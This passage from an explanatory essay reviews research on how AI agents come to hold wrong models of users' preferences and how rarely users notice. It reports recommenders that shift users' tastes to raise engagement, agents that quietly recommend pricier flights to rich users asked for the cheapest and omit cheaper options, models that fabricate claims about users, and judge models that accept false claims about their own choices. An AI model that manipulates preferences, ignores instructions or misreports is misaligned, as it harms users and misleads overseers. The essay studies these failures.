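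So greater accuracy can speed up the drift in a user's tastes, and a user who compares the feed with their current taste will find nothing wrong. Occasional random suggestions can slow the drift, but they can also speed it up by helping the system find the items that hook the user most. A more reliable remedy is to limit how often any item appears, which requires a steady supply of new ones. These conclusions assume that interests reinforce themselves, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that studies of real platforms conflict.

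A platform might be able to detect such a drift even if its users can't. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a neural network on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The network could predict how their preferences would change under a different recommender before anyone deployed it. A separate comparison tested one recommender that maximized immediate engagement and another that maximized engagement over the whole interaction. The long-term recommender scored higher when judged by the preferences users had at each moment (7.49 against 5.71), but much lower when judged by the preferences they had started with (−0.08 against 1.99).

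The researchers then also rewarded the long-term recommender for satisfying users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score on initial preferences rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues had designed the simulation to reward shifting people's preferences, so these results show that such shifts are possible, but not how often they happen.

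### A gap that closes before the user notices

The sequential test can show how such a drift affects the time to notice. In the earlier example, with disappointment rates of 10% and 20%, each outcome supplied 0.044 units of evidence on average, and the user needed 2.65 units, or about 60 outcomes, to notice.

Now let the user's preferences move towards the agent's choices, so that the ten-point gap shrinks by a fraction h with each outcome. The evidence in an outcome is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it shrinks faster than the gap does. After n outcomes the user has, on average,

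total evidence = 0.044 · [1 − (1−h)²ⁿ] / [1 − (1−h)²].

If h is 0.005, half a percent per outcome, the total reaches the limit of 2.65 after about 90 outcomes instead of 60. For someone who gives one verdict a day on a feed, that means three months instead of two. If h is 0.02, the gap halves every 34 outcomes and the average user's total never exceeds about 1.1 units, however long they wait, though some users would still reach the limit through a run of bad luck. The average user never reaches the limit if h is above about 0.008.

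These figures overstate the user's ability to notice the error, because they assume that the user adjusts the test as the gap closes. A user who kept scoring outcomes in the original way would start to lose evidence of the error once the disappointment rate fell below about 14.5%, which takes about 40 outcomes when h is 0.02. After that, each week of tolerable results would count in the agent's favour, and the user would probably eventually conclude that the model had been right.

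Nobody seems to have measured h for a personal agent. In laboratory experiments, people's preferences can shift after a secret swap, but we can't infer a rate of change over months of use from a shift after one choice.

The same arithmetic applies when the agent learns and adapts to the user. Disappointments become rarer at the same pace, so the user can't tell from the results alone which of the two has changed. To tell, they would need a record of what they wanted at the start.

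### Eight answers to whose preferences count

A designer who knows that preferences can change has to decide which ones the agent should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical description of a decision-making agent to include this choice. The standard version scores every action with one fixed function, but in the extended version the score also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the agent's actions can change.

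Their main example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories. At present he would want it never to show them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to. The first such post scores −100 because Bob objects to it, but it converts him, so each later one scores +100. An agent that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead.

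The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at each moment | Rewards the agent for making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the user ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection, so it favours influence even more |
| Initial reward | Those the user started with | Can hold the user to old views, or make their later self miserable |
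| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have developed without the agent | Gives up on helping the user to develop better ones, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided that they develop as they would have without the agent | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
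| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the agent may still push the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have, none of which may rate the agent as worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The initial-reward objective isn't necessarily safe, even though the agent gains nothing from changing how the user will score it. Carroll and colleagues give two examples. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent optimizing for his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. In the second example, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences. If he later drifted away from those beliefs, the agent would work to bring him back to them. Asking Bob again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because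 he would give the same answer while he was locked in. An audit of the preference model would fail for the same reason, because Bob would read the entry about conspiracy theories and agree with it.

These toy examples are meant to show that each objective can fail, not how often it would. They also assume the agent knows the user's preferences and how they change, which no real agent does.

### Is the agent still wrong once the user agrees with it?

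Once a user has come to prefer the agent's choices, the preference model matches what the user wants, so there is no mismatch left to notice. A satisfaction survey taken then would get honest, favourable answers. Whether the agent is still wrong depends on whether it should be judged by the user's original preferences or their new ones.

The strongest reason to favor a user's earlier preferences is that the agent didn't produce them. If later approval were enough, an agent could justify any change in a user by making it thorough enough that the user approved of it. People also sometimes ask to be held to an earlier decision. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. Yang found a real case. A programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code, and was delighted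 when the assistant later declined a request for it. The founder who wanted to keep the company private had given no such permission, so the same reason can't justify what the assistants did when they wrote about a pause.

But people also change their minds for good reasons, and they have to live with the results. If someone starts therapy with harmful habits of thought, their chatbot should not keep defending those habits. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests following later answers when they reflect better-formed preferences, and possibly ignoring them when people have stopped considering all the information. In the simulations of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), tying an assistant more firmly to people's past preferences left the population worse off, although faster learning might offset some of the loss. The paper also cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues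 that a rational choice should give weight to one's past, present and expected future selves, whereas an agent that learns only from history gives no weight to the future ones.

Neither side's argument settles what to do about Bob, because his approval would look the same whether the agent had informed him or worn him down. The formal description doesn't settle it either, because the same numbers would fit someone who hates running until a coach gets them into it, and most people would judge that case differently. This is a reason to judge the change by how it came about, including whether the user knew about the influence, knew of alternatives and could have stopped it.

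*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits based on part of this idea. It accepts that preferences change, but would cap how far a system may shift them, both in total and in a single step. In the shrinking-gap example, a per-step cap that kept h below about 0.008 would also leave the average user with enough evidence to notice the error. However, both caps would restrict good influence as well as bad, and a strict one would stop the running coach too.

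Limits of this kind also need a baseline, since some of the change in a user's preferences would have happened without the agent. Random recommendations are a crude baseline for a feed, but it is harder to estimate what hotels someone would have wanted after a year of booking their own. A dated note of the user's preferences from before the agent took over would show that they had changed, but not how much of the change the agent caused.

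A mismatch in preferences can sometimes help the user. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver who picks the best of three routes 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second best for the best. A navigation app whose preferences differ from the driver's offers only the best and worst routes. The driver never confuses those two, so always chooses correctly. An app that shared the driver's preferences would have offered the two best routes, and the driver would have chosen the wrong one 10% of the time. The mismatch helps only because the driver makes the final choice and can recognize the worst route. If the app chose alone, it could pick the worst one.

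## Experiments on how agents acquire wrong preferences

The waiting times calculated earlier use a guess that one decision in ten is wrong. Experiments offer better figures for how often an agent is wrong about its user's preferences from the start, before the user's tastes change. Some test how well people convey their preferences to an agent. Others test what language models guess about a user from a few facts and how they act on those guesses.

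### Telling an agent what you want, or showing it

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ask whether an agent does better with its user's written instructions (stated preferences) or with a record of the user's past choices (revealed preferences). In their example, a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

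They tested this with lotteries, meaning gambles with known prizes and odds. The 267 adults in the analysis, all in the United States, went through four steps:

1. They chose between two lotteries, 13 times.
2. They wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look at their 13 choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on it.
3. They decided whether an agent acting for them should get the choices or the instruction.
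4. They chose between 13 new pairs of lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' choices.

For each person, Ellis and Huang then set up two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5. One was given the 13 earlier choices and the other was given the instruction, and both chose from the 13 new pairs. The agents' choices could determine a person's bonus, so people had a financial incentive to write a good instruction.

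| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| An AI-written description of the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is small but statistically clear. More surprisingly, an agent that knew nothing about the person (first row) already matched 65% of their choices, so a written instruction added less than one match in every 13 choices. Two observed choices did as well as an instruction if they came from the harder pairs. In an easy pair, one lottery is plainly better, so nearly everyone picks it and the agent learns little about the individual.

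The instructions fell short mainly because of how people wrote them. The AI-written descriptions drew only on the 13 choices, and agents using them did about as well as agents using the choices themselves, so words can convey these preferences. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's descriptions. People also used "highest" and "chance" five times as often, while the AI used "expected" and "value" seven times as often. An agent told to go for the highest chance of winning can't infer how much prize money the person would give up for a better chance.

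The gap was widest for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. In one of the best-known violations, described by the economist Maurice Allais, someone prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The theory rules out this switch because both chances have fallen to a quarter of what they were. The experiment could detect up to four reversals of this general kind. People who showed none did about equally well with either agent. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with the instruction but only 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest this may be because these people have more complicated preferences, which they can express through choices without having to explain them.

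People were also poor at predicting which agent would serve them better. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with the instruction did better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% had picked the better agent, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. They picked before either agent had acted, so this result doesn't show whether they would have noticed the difference in use. But experience might not help much either. By the sequential test described earlier, a user would need about 1,160 judged choices, or more than three years at one a day, to tell an agent that matches 71% of their choices from one that matches 74%.

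If an agent got 29% of its decisions wrong, as with the written instructions, users would take about 17 weeks on average to spot a first error instead of 50, with the other inputs unchanged. The 29% probably overstates how often the agent was at fault, because people don't always choose the same lottery twice. Lotteries may also be harder to describe than hotels or groceries. And they don't test the main weakness of revealed preferences, since an agent that learned from the party guest's handfuls of potato chips would match the guest's next handful very well.

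An assistant often has both a user's instruction and a record of their choices, and these can conflict. Ellis and Huang gave agents both and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instruction in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A user who switched assistants could therefore end up with a different preference model, even with the same instructions and history.

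### Guessing the rest from three facts

Users rarely tell an assistant everything relevant to a task, so it has to guess. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measure how much it guesses with a benchmark called MirageBench. They created 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and gave the models only three facts about each one. For example, Alex Chen works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. Twelve models then carried out six tasks for each user, such as choosing a $100 birthday present or describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out every claim about the user, 143,616 in all, and sorted them into four classes:

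| Class | What supports the claim | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | Alex enjoys rock climbing | 26% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | A user who was still watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl | 32% |
| Stereotype | What people of that kind are supposedly like | A software engineer's home has a modern, functional design | 11% |
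| Fabricated | Nothing | A climber with a cat is looking for an adventurous partner | 31% |

Claims in the last two classes count as over-inferred. Their share ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A human annotator sorted 400 of the claims without seeing the labeling model's answers, and agreed with that model 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred.

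An over-inferred claim can be true. If a model writes that Alex's home is modern, and this matches Alex's hidden profile, the claim still counts as over-inferred because Alex never said anything about the home. The 35% to 49% is therefore the share of the model's description that is guesswork, and the share that is wrong must be lower. Correct guesses still affect how long users take to notice wrong preferences, because they give users no sign that the agent is guessing.

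The rate also depends on the task. Describing a home the model knows nothing about requires making things up, and 58% of the claims in those answers were over-inferred. The figure was 27% for birthday presents, where a model could use the hobbies the user had mentioned. The rules were also strict, counting a claim as over-inferred if the three facts didn't support it, even if the task itself implied it. An example is the claim that someone asking for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip.

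The models were much more careful when Sun and colleagues asked them only to list what they could infer about a user, and just 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences were incorrect. Asking an assistant what it knows about a user may therefore understate how much it guesses while doing a task. Asking a model to check its finished work isn't a reliable way to compare assistants either. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as over-inferred, compared with the judge's 49%, while Kimi K2.5 classed 58% of its claims that way, compared with the judge's 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it, though with so few models this could be chance.

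In a small pilot, each model updated a stored profile of the user after every new message over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes per user. The five models that accumulated the most attributes removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round, and the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. In one profile, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it even after the user described, in the seventh, visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

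The pilot covered only two invented users, and its prompt told the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the profiles were likely to grow. The differences between models are more informative because they all had the same prompt. GPT-5.4-nano replaced about 82% of its entries each round and ended with 15. A long profile is tedious to read, and one that changes this quickly may be completely different by the next day, so neither suits a user who wants to find a mistake.

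Stored memories from real users look much better. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories that people had donated along with their conversations. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. A language model compared each memory with what the user had written and classified 77% as restating or summarizing it and another 14% as following logically from it. Only 5% had weak support and 4% had none, and some of the 4% may have come from uploaded files that the model couldn't see.

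The 9% of ChatGPT memories with weak or no support is far below MirageBench's average of 42%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because ChatGPT chose what to save from a conversation, while the models in MirageBench had to write something about a person they knew little about. Even at the lower rate, a typical user would have about three poorly supported memories, since the 65 people who had any memories averaged 32 each. One weakly supported memory recorded that a user liked Nirvana, based on a request for bands like Nirvana. That is probably true, and a user who read it would probably leave it alone. But the same inference would be wrong for someone looking for music for a friend's party.

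### Acting on a guess about money

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on a wrong guess that could cost users money, namely that someone with a high income wants to pay more. The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex. Half were rich and half were poor, and they also differed in job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Thirteen agents each searched a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced between $91 and $883, and recommended five. They did the same for health insurance plans and for doctoral programmes in computer science.

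In some trials the agents could look up the profile of the user, Alex, and in others they could read an inbox of ten emails. An email about tax mentioned capital gains of $847,000 if Alex was rich and wages of $31,400 if Alex was poor. Nobody told the agents to take wealth into account. The requests were the same for the rich and poor versions of Alex, so a consistent difference in the average price had to come from what the agents had learned about the user.

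Eight of the 13 agents recommended more expensive options to the rich users in every type of purchase for which they gave enough valid answers. When the agents had access to full profiles, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price differences on average, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's differences were $92 and $122. GPT-5-nano usually looked up the user's finances too, but its flight recommendations differed by only $13.

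For a neutral request such as "Find me a flight", this isn't clearly a mistake. A rich traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the more expensive recommendations made anyone worse off. But when the users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the rich users and $128 to the poor ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly followed the instruction, with gaps of about $20 between the two groups. The agents rarely said they had weighed price against anything else, and usually presented the more expensive flight without saying that a cheaper one existed.

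The researchers suspect that an agent may read "cheapest" as the cheapest option that would suit someone with this much money. A number leaves less room for interpretation, and when users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable agents, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The traveller in Melbourne could likewise avoid the problem by giving a maximum layover in hours, but only if they thought of layovers beforehand.

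Hiding personal information narrowed the gap only if the user hid the right details. With financial details blocked, the gap for flights fell to between −$11 and $17 across all the agents. Blocking details of the user's job instead raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the agent then relied more on the financial details. The agents could also learn about users' wealth without a filled-in profile. After opening two emails, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost rich users $248 more.

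### Why one user can't see the pattern

A rich user might ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for the cheapest flight and get five real flights averaging $336, with a reason for each. They wouldn't see the list averaging $128 that a poor user got for the same request. The gap is between the average results of two groups, and a single user sees results from only one of them.

This user could still catch the error by searching for flights themselves and seeing that the agent had not found the cheapest. But they would not know why. The agent might have searched badly, or the cheap seats might have sold out in the meantime, and nothing in the list would lead them to suspect an email about tax.

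After a neutral request, even a full search wouldn't show the user whether the agent had their preferences wrong. A $400 flight can be a reasonable choice over a $91 one for someone who named no price. The user would have to know what the agent would have recommended if it had known nothing about their income. They could test this by repeating the request with access to their profile and email turned off, but recommendations can vary between runs, so they might have to repeat it many times. The researchers ran 325,000 trials in total.

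Comparing agents may not help either. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to recommend more expensive options to the same users, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 between models. A user who asked a second assistant with access to the same inbox could easily get a similar list and take it as confirmation. Comparing recommendations with a friend who earns much less would be more useful, as long as both made the same request on the same day.

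Poor users may have more trouble than rich users noticing that an agent has their preferences wrong. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about its users, an agent that knew about them recommended flights that were on average $51 cheaper for poor users and $85 more expensive for rich users. A poor user who would have paid extra for a direct flight sees a list of cheap flights, with no unexpectedly high price to make them suspicious.

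### When people judge answers based on their own memories

An agent can also remember a user correctly and still give a worse answer because it brings up what it remembers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but only one with access to memories from the person's profile and recent life. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive, and the labels didn't show which answer came from the model with memories.

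| What the prompt told the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant (ordinary prompting) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under ordinary prompting, memory did not reliably improve answers on average, but the results differed between models. People preferred the answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48.1% against 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% against 34.9%), but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (59.5% against 30.7%).

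Memory helped in one case and got in the way in another. In the first, someone asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting, without saying what they were. Memory included a plan to watch a film trilogy, so the model could suggest one film an evening, and the person slightly preferred that answer. In the second, someone asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. Memory included that person's most productive time, around noon, so the model suggested starting at 12:00. The person much preferred the other answer, which suggested working at their "best-focus time" and asked for the current time. They gave no reason, but a suggestion to start at noon would not help if noon had already passed.

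Language models may give such answers partly because they tend to reuse whatever text they are given. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) identifies this tendency as the main cause of excessive personalization. An assistant that retrieves nine memories for every question, as in the October experiment, would then be likely to mention some of them whether or not they are relevant.

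These percentages don't describe everyday use. For each participant, the researchers started with about 100 questions and kept the 15 for which memory had changed the answer most, leaving out the many for which it would have made little difference. People's judgments were also inconsistent. Ten participants who judged the same pairs again three days later preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

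Outside the experiment, someone who gets only the answer built around noon has no plainer version to compare it with, so they don't examine the decision to use that memory. Developers may miss the problem too if they rely on automatic evaluation. On pairs where people had a clear preference, GPT-5.2 acting as a judge favoured the answer with memory 67% of the time, while the people themselves favoured it 45% of the time. A company that tuned its assistant to score well with such a judge would make it mention memories more often than users want.

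### What invented users can and cannot show

MirageBench and the wealth experiment use invented users, which for some purposes are better than real ones. A researcher can give 32 invented users called Alex the same request and vary only their circumstances, so that the effect of wealth isn't confused with that of taste or phrasing. Researchers also know exactly what each invented user has told the model. With a real user, a claim by the model that looks fabricated may come from a conversation the researchers haven't seen.

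These experiments show how an agent responds to a given input, but not how often real users supply such an input. Most people's finances lie between capital gains of $847,000 and wages of $31,400, so the average difference between real users could well be smaller. A real inbox also holds far more than ten emails. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights fell from $248 when it could open only two emails to $59 when it could open all ten, apparently because the other emails diluted the financial ones. Thousands of emails might dilute them further, unless the agent searched for the financial ones.

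Synthetic conversations can also make the agent's task too easy. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract lasting facts about users from real conversations and from three sets of synthetic ones. People who checked the results judged an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations to be problematic. The most common fault among the doubtful cases was overgeneralization, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another example, the model took a user to have five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. But the checkers weren't the users themselves, and they often disagreed with each other.

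Only real users can say whether an inference fits them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users were mostly curious, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, in some cases because it misrepresented them. Some wanted to correct or remove the inference, which a few interfaces allow. An invented user such as the rich Alex can't say whether the $336 flight was worth it, because Alex has no opinion about flights beyond what the researchers wrote.

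A simulated user can't notice an error unless someone programs it to. Researchers can have a language model play the user and object to mistakes, but the delay before it objects reflects that model's behavior rather than a person's. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) compared simulated users with real participants when an assistant mentioned something personal about them, such as an attribute it had inferred. The two groups reacted in much the same way, though the real participants corrected the assistant somewhat more often. The researchers didn't record participants' true attributes, so we can't tell how many wrong inferences they left uncorrected.

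## Experiments that secretly swap people's choices

To measure how often people notice a wrong choice, researchers need real people rather than invented users, and a choice that is certain to be wrong. Choice blindness experiments, devised by psychologists at Lund University in Sweden, provide both. After a person chooses, the experimenter secretly hands over the option they rejected and waits to see whether they object. Many people don't, and some explain why they prefer the option they turned down.

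### Faces, jam and politics

In the first experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick with photographs of women's faces. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, describe how a swapped trial works:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two faces for four seconds. A card showing the other face is hidden behind each one.
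2. The experimenter lays the photographs face down, and the participant points to the face they find more attractive.
3. The experimenter slides the hidden card across the table and drops the other one into her own lap.
4. The participant picks up the card, which shows the face they rejected, and explains why they chose it.

In the 2005 experiment, people objected to 13% of the swaps when they happened. Their explanations for the swapped choices were much like those for their real choices, and some people praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

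*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes several later versions. In one, shoppers at a supermarket stand compared two jams by taste or two teas by smell. The jars had a hidden second chamber, so the experimenter could switch the contents before the shopper tried their choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with tastes as different as spicy cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected fewer than half.

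Another version took place in the streets of Malmö and Lund during the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. People marked their opinions on 12 statements, such as one about the tax on petrol. While pretending to take notes, the experimenter filled in a second answer slip that favoured the opposing side, then stuck it over the original. When people went through the answers and explained some of them, they noticed only 20% of the altered ones. Ninety-one percent accepted a total score that put them on the wrong side of the left–right divide. When asked again how they would vote, 10% had switched sides, and another 22% had gone from firm support to undecided.

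The people who did notice an altered answer almost always concluded that they had misunderstood the question the first time, so they did not suspect the questionnaire.

An experiment with hypothetical gambles is closer to an audit of a preference model. People made a series of choices, such as between a 45% chance of losing £100 and a certain loss of £50. They then saw every question again with a choice highlighted as theirs, and had to confirm or reject it. For some questions, the highlighted choice was wrong. Very few people noticed, and they were as satisfied with the wrong choices as with their real ones. So people asked to check a record of their own choices can still approve the errors, at least when the choices are as forgettable as these.

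### How an accepted error can become a preference

The 2013 experiments tested what happens to people's preferences after a swap. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs and explained their choice for six of the pairs. The experimenter swapped the faces in three of those six. After each explanation, they rated the attractiveness of the face in their hand and then of the other face. Later they chose from all the pairs again, without any swaps, and then rated every face on its own.

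People noticed 11% of the 120 swaps at once and another 9% during the first rating, when the experimenter handed them the face they had originally chosen. They mentioned a further 13% only in the debriefing, a final interview in which the experimenter asked whether anything had seemed strange. Even if all of these count as noticed, people missed two thirds of the swaps. The 11% is probably the most relevant figure for a personal agent, because it rarely shows its user the rejected option and doesn't hold a debriefing.

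The swaps also affected people's second choices:

| What happened the first time | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% |
| Swap (all) | 56.6% |
| Swap that the person noticed | 82.5% |
| Swap that the person didn't notice | 43.8% |

Much of the earlier evidence that choosing something makes people like it more was flawed, because a choice also reveals what someone already liked. A higher rating afterwards may only reflect that existing taste. The card trick avoids this because the experimenter assigned the swaps at random. People's original preferences should have been about as strong in the swapped pairs as in the others, so the swap itself must have caused most or all of the 37-point drop between the first two rows. The last row is weaker evidence, because people may have missed swaps mainly when they hardly cared which face they got, and they would have chosen less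 consistently between those faces anyway.

Seeing more of the rejected face doesn't alone explain the result. In a second experiment, people who held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a swap.

The swaps weakened people's original preferences more than they reversed them. When people chose again after an unnoticed swap, they picked each face about half the time. In the final rating, the face they had originally chosen was again rated higher on average, but by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.2 points for pairs without a swap. This is lock-in on a very small scale, since one wrong result moved people's preferences towards the error. The experimenter swapped each pair only once, so the results don't show whether an agent that repeated the same mistake every week would shift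 preferences further.

### A week later

People made those second choices in the same session. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether such a shift lasts. People rated their agreement with 12 policy statements on a tablet, from 0 to 100. The app moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers with them, including those two. People could press a button to change any answer that looked wrong. They corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment, with 140 people, and 50% in the second, with 232.

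They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week. The table gives the share of answers that were then on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it:

| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
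| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| Not altered | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

The first row exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to opinions they were less sure of, and those opinions might have changed anyway. It is fairer to count all the altered answers together, since the app picked them at random. A week later, 26% and 27% of all altered answers were on the opposite side, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered ones. This effect is smaller but still substantial for a single false answer that nobody argued for.

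How long a shift lasts seems to vary. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment with faces in which the effect had disappeared after a week. The 2013 paper cites one in which some shifts lasted up to three years. In that study, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see, but the screen had shown only nonsense symbols. They had rated the destinations equally beforehand, so the false choice didn't have to overcome a clear preference.

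Half of the participants in the tablet experiments had to give reasons for the answers on the screen, and the other half only had to confirm them. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who gave reasons shifted about ten points further on the 100-point scale. An assistant that asks "why do you prefer this?" about a wrong entry in its memory might therefore strengthen the error. But those who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the altered answers (53% against 44%, and 56% against 46%), although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

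People were more likely to correct an answer if they had been confident in it. In the second experiment, those who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also corrected more answers, but those who described themselves as more involved in politics did not.

### Swapping people's verdicts on AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to a kind of judgment developers often use to train language models, in which people choose the better of two answers. Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them judge 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. One pair answered the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as specific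 and accurate.

People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. I cited this 9% earlier to support the guess that users spot about one in ten of the wrong decisions they inspect.

The 9% includes only cases where the person explicitly wrote that the answer shown wasn't the one they had selected, based on Wu's use of language models to classify the justifications. In another 69 cases, people justified their original answer instead of the one on the page. Some of them may have noticed the swap and ignored it, while others may have written from memory without reading the page closely. If all of them noticed, the detection rate would be 44%. In the earlier example of an agent making 20 decisions a week, the average wait for a first spotted error would then fall from 56 weeks to about 11.

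Wu also tested whether developers would notice if many of the verdicts in their training data were wrong. Developers use these verdicts to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Wu reversed some of the verdicts in a set of 160,800 pairs, trained reward models on the result, and checked how often the models agreed with human verdicts on new pairs. For the smaller of the two types of model, accuracy fell as follows:

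| Share of training verdicts reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

When half of the verdicts are reversed, they contain no information, so 17.4 points is the model's entire advantage over guessing. Reversing 10% removed only about a twentieth of that advantage, which a routine accuracy check could easily miss. Reversing 30% removed about a quarter.

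The gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving by the time 16% of the verdicts were wrong, or 33% for the larger model. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the training verdicts were reversed, the picks were no better than random, as judged by a model trained on the unaltered verdicts. But the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

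The two parts of the study are only loosely connected. Wu deliberately reversed the training verdicts. The 50 participants gave their verdicts before any swap, so an ordinary system would have recorded them correctly. The results are more relevant to an agent that treats a lack of complaints as approval. If users don't object to its wrong choices, its training data will contain errors of this kind, and the developer's accuracy test may not reveal them.

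Using a language model in place of a human judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine nearly always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu correctly named a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

### Noticing without saying so

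All of these experiments count what people report, but people may notice a swap and say nothing. The psychologists Moore and Haggard raised this possibility in a 2006 commentary. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) is a reply to it. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the first experiment had ruled out a fear of speaking up. In 2013 the Lund group described data it had not yet published on people's pupils, which tend to widen when something is surprising. They widened after swaps that people reported but not after the others.

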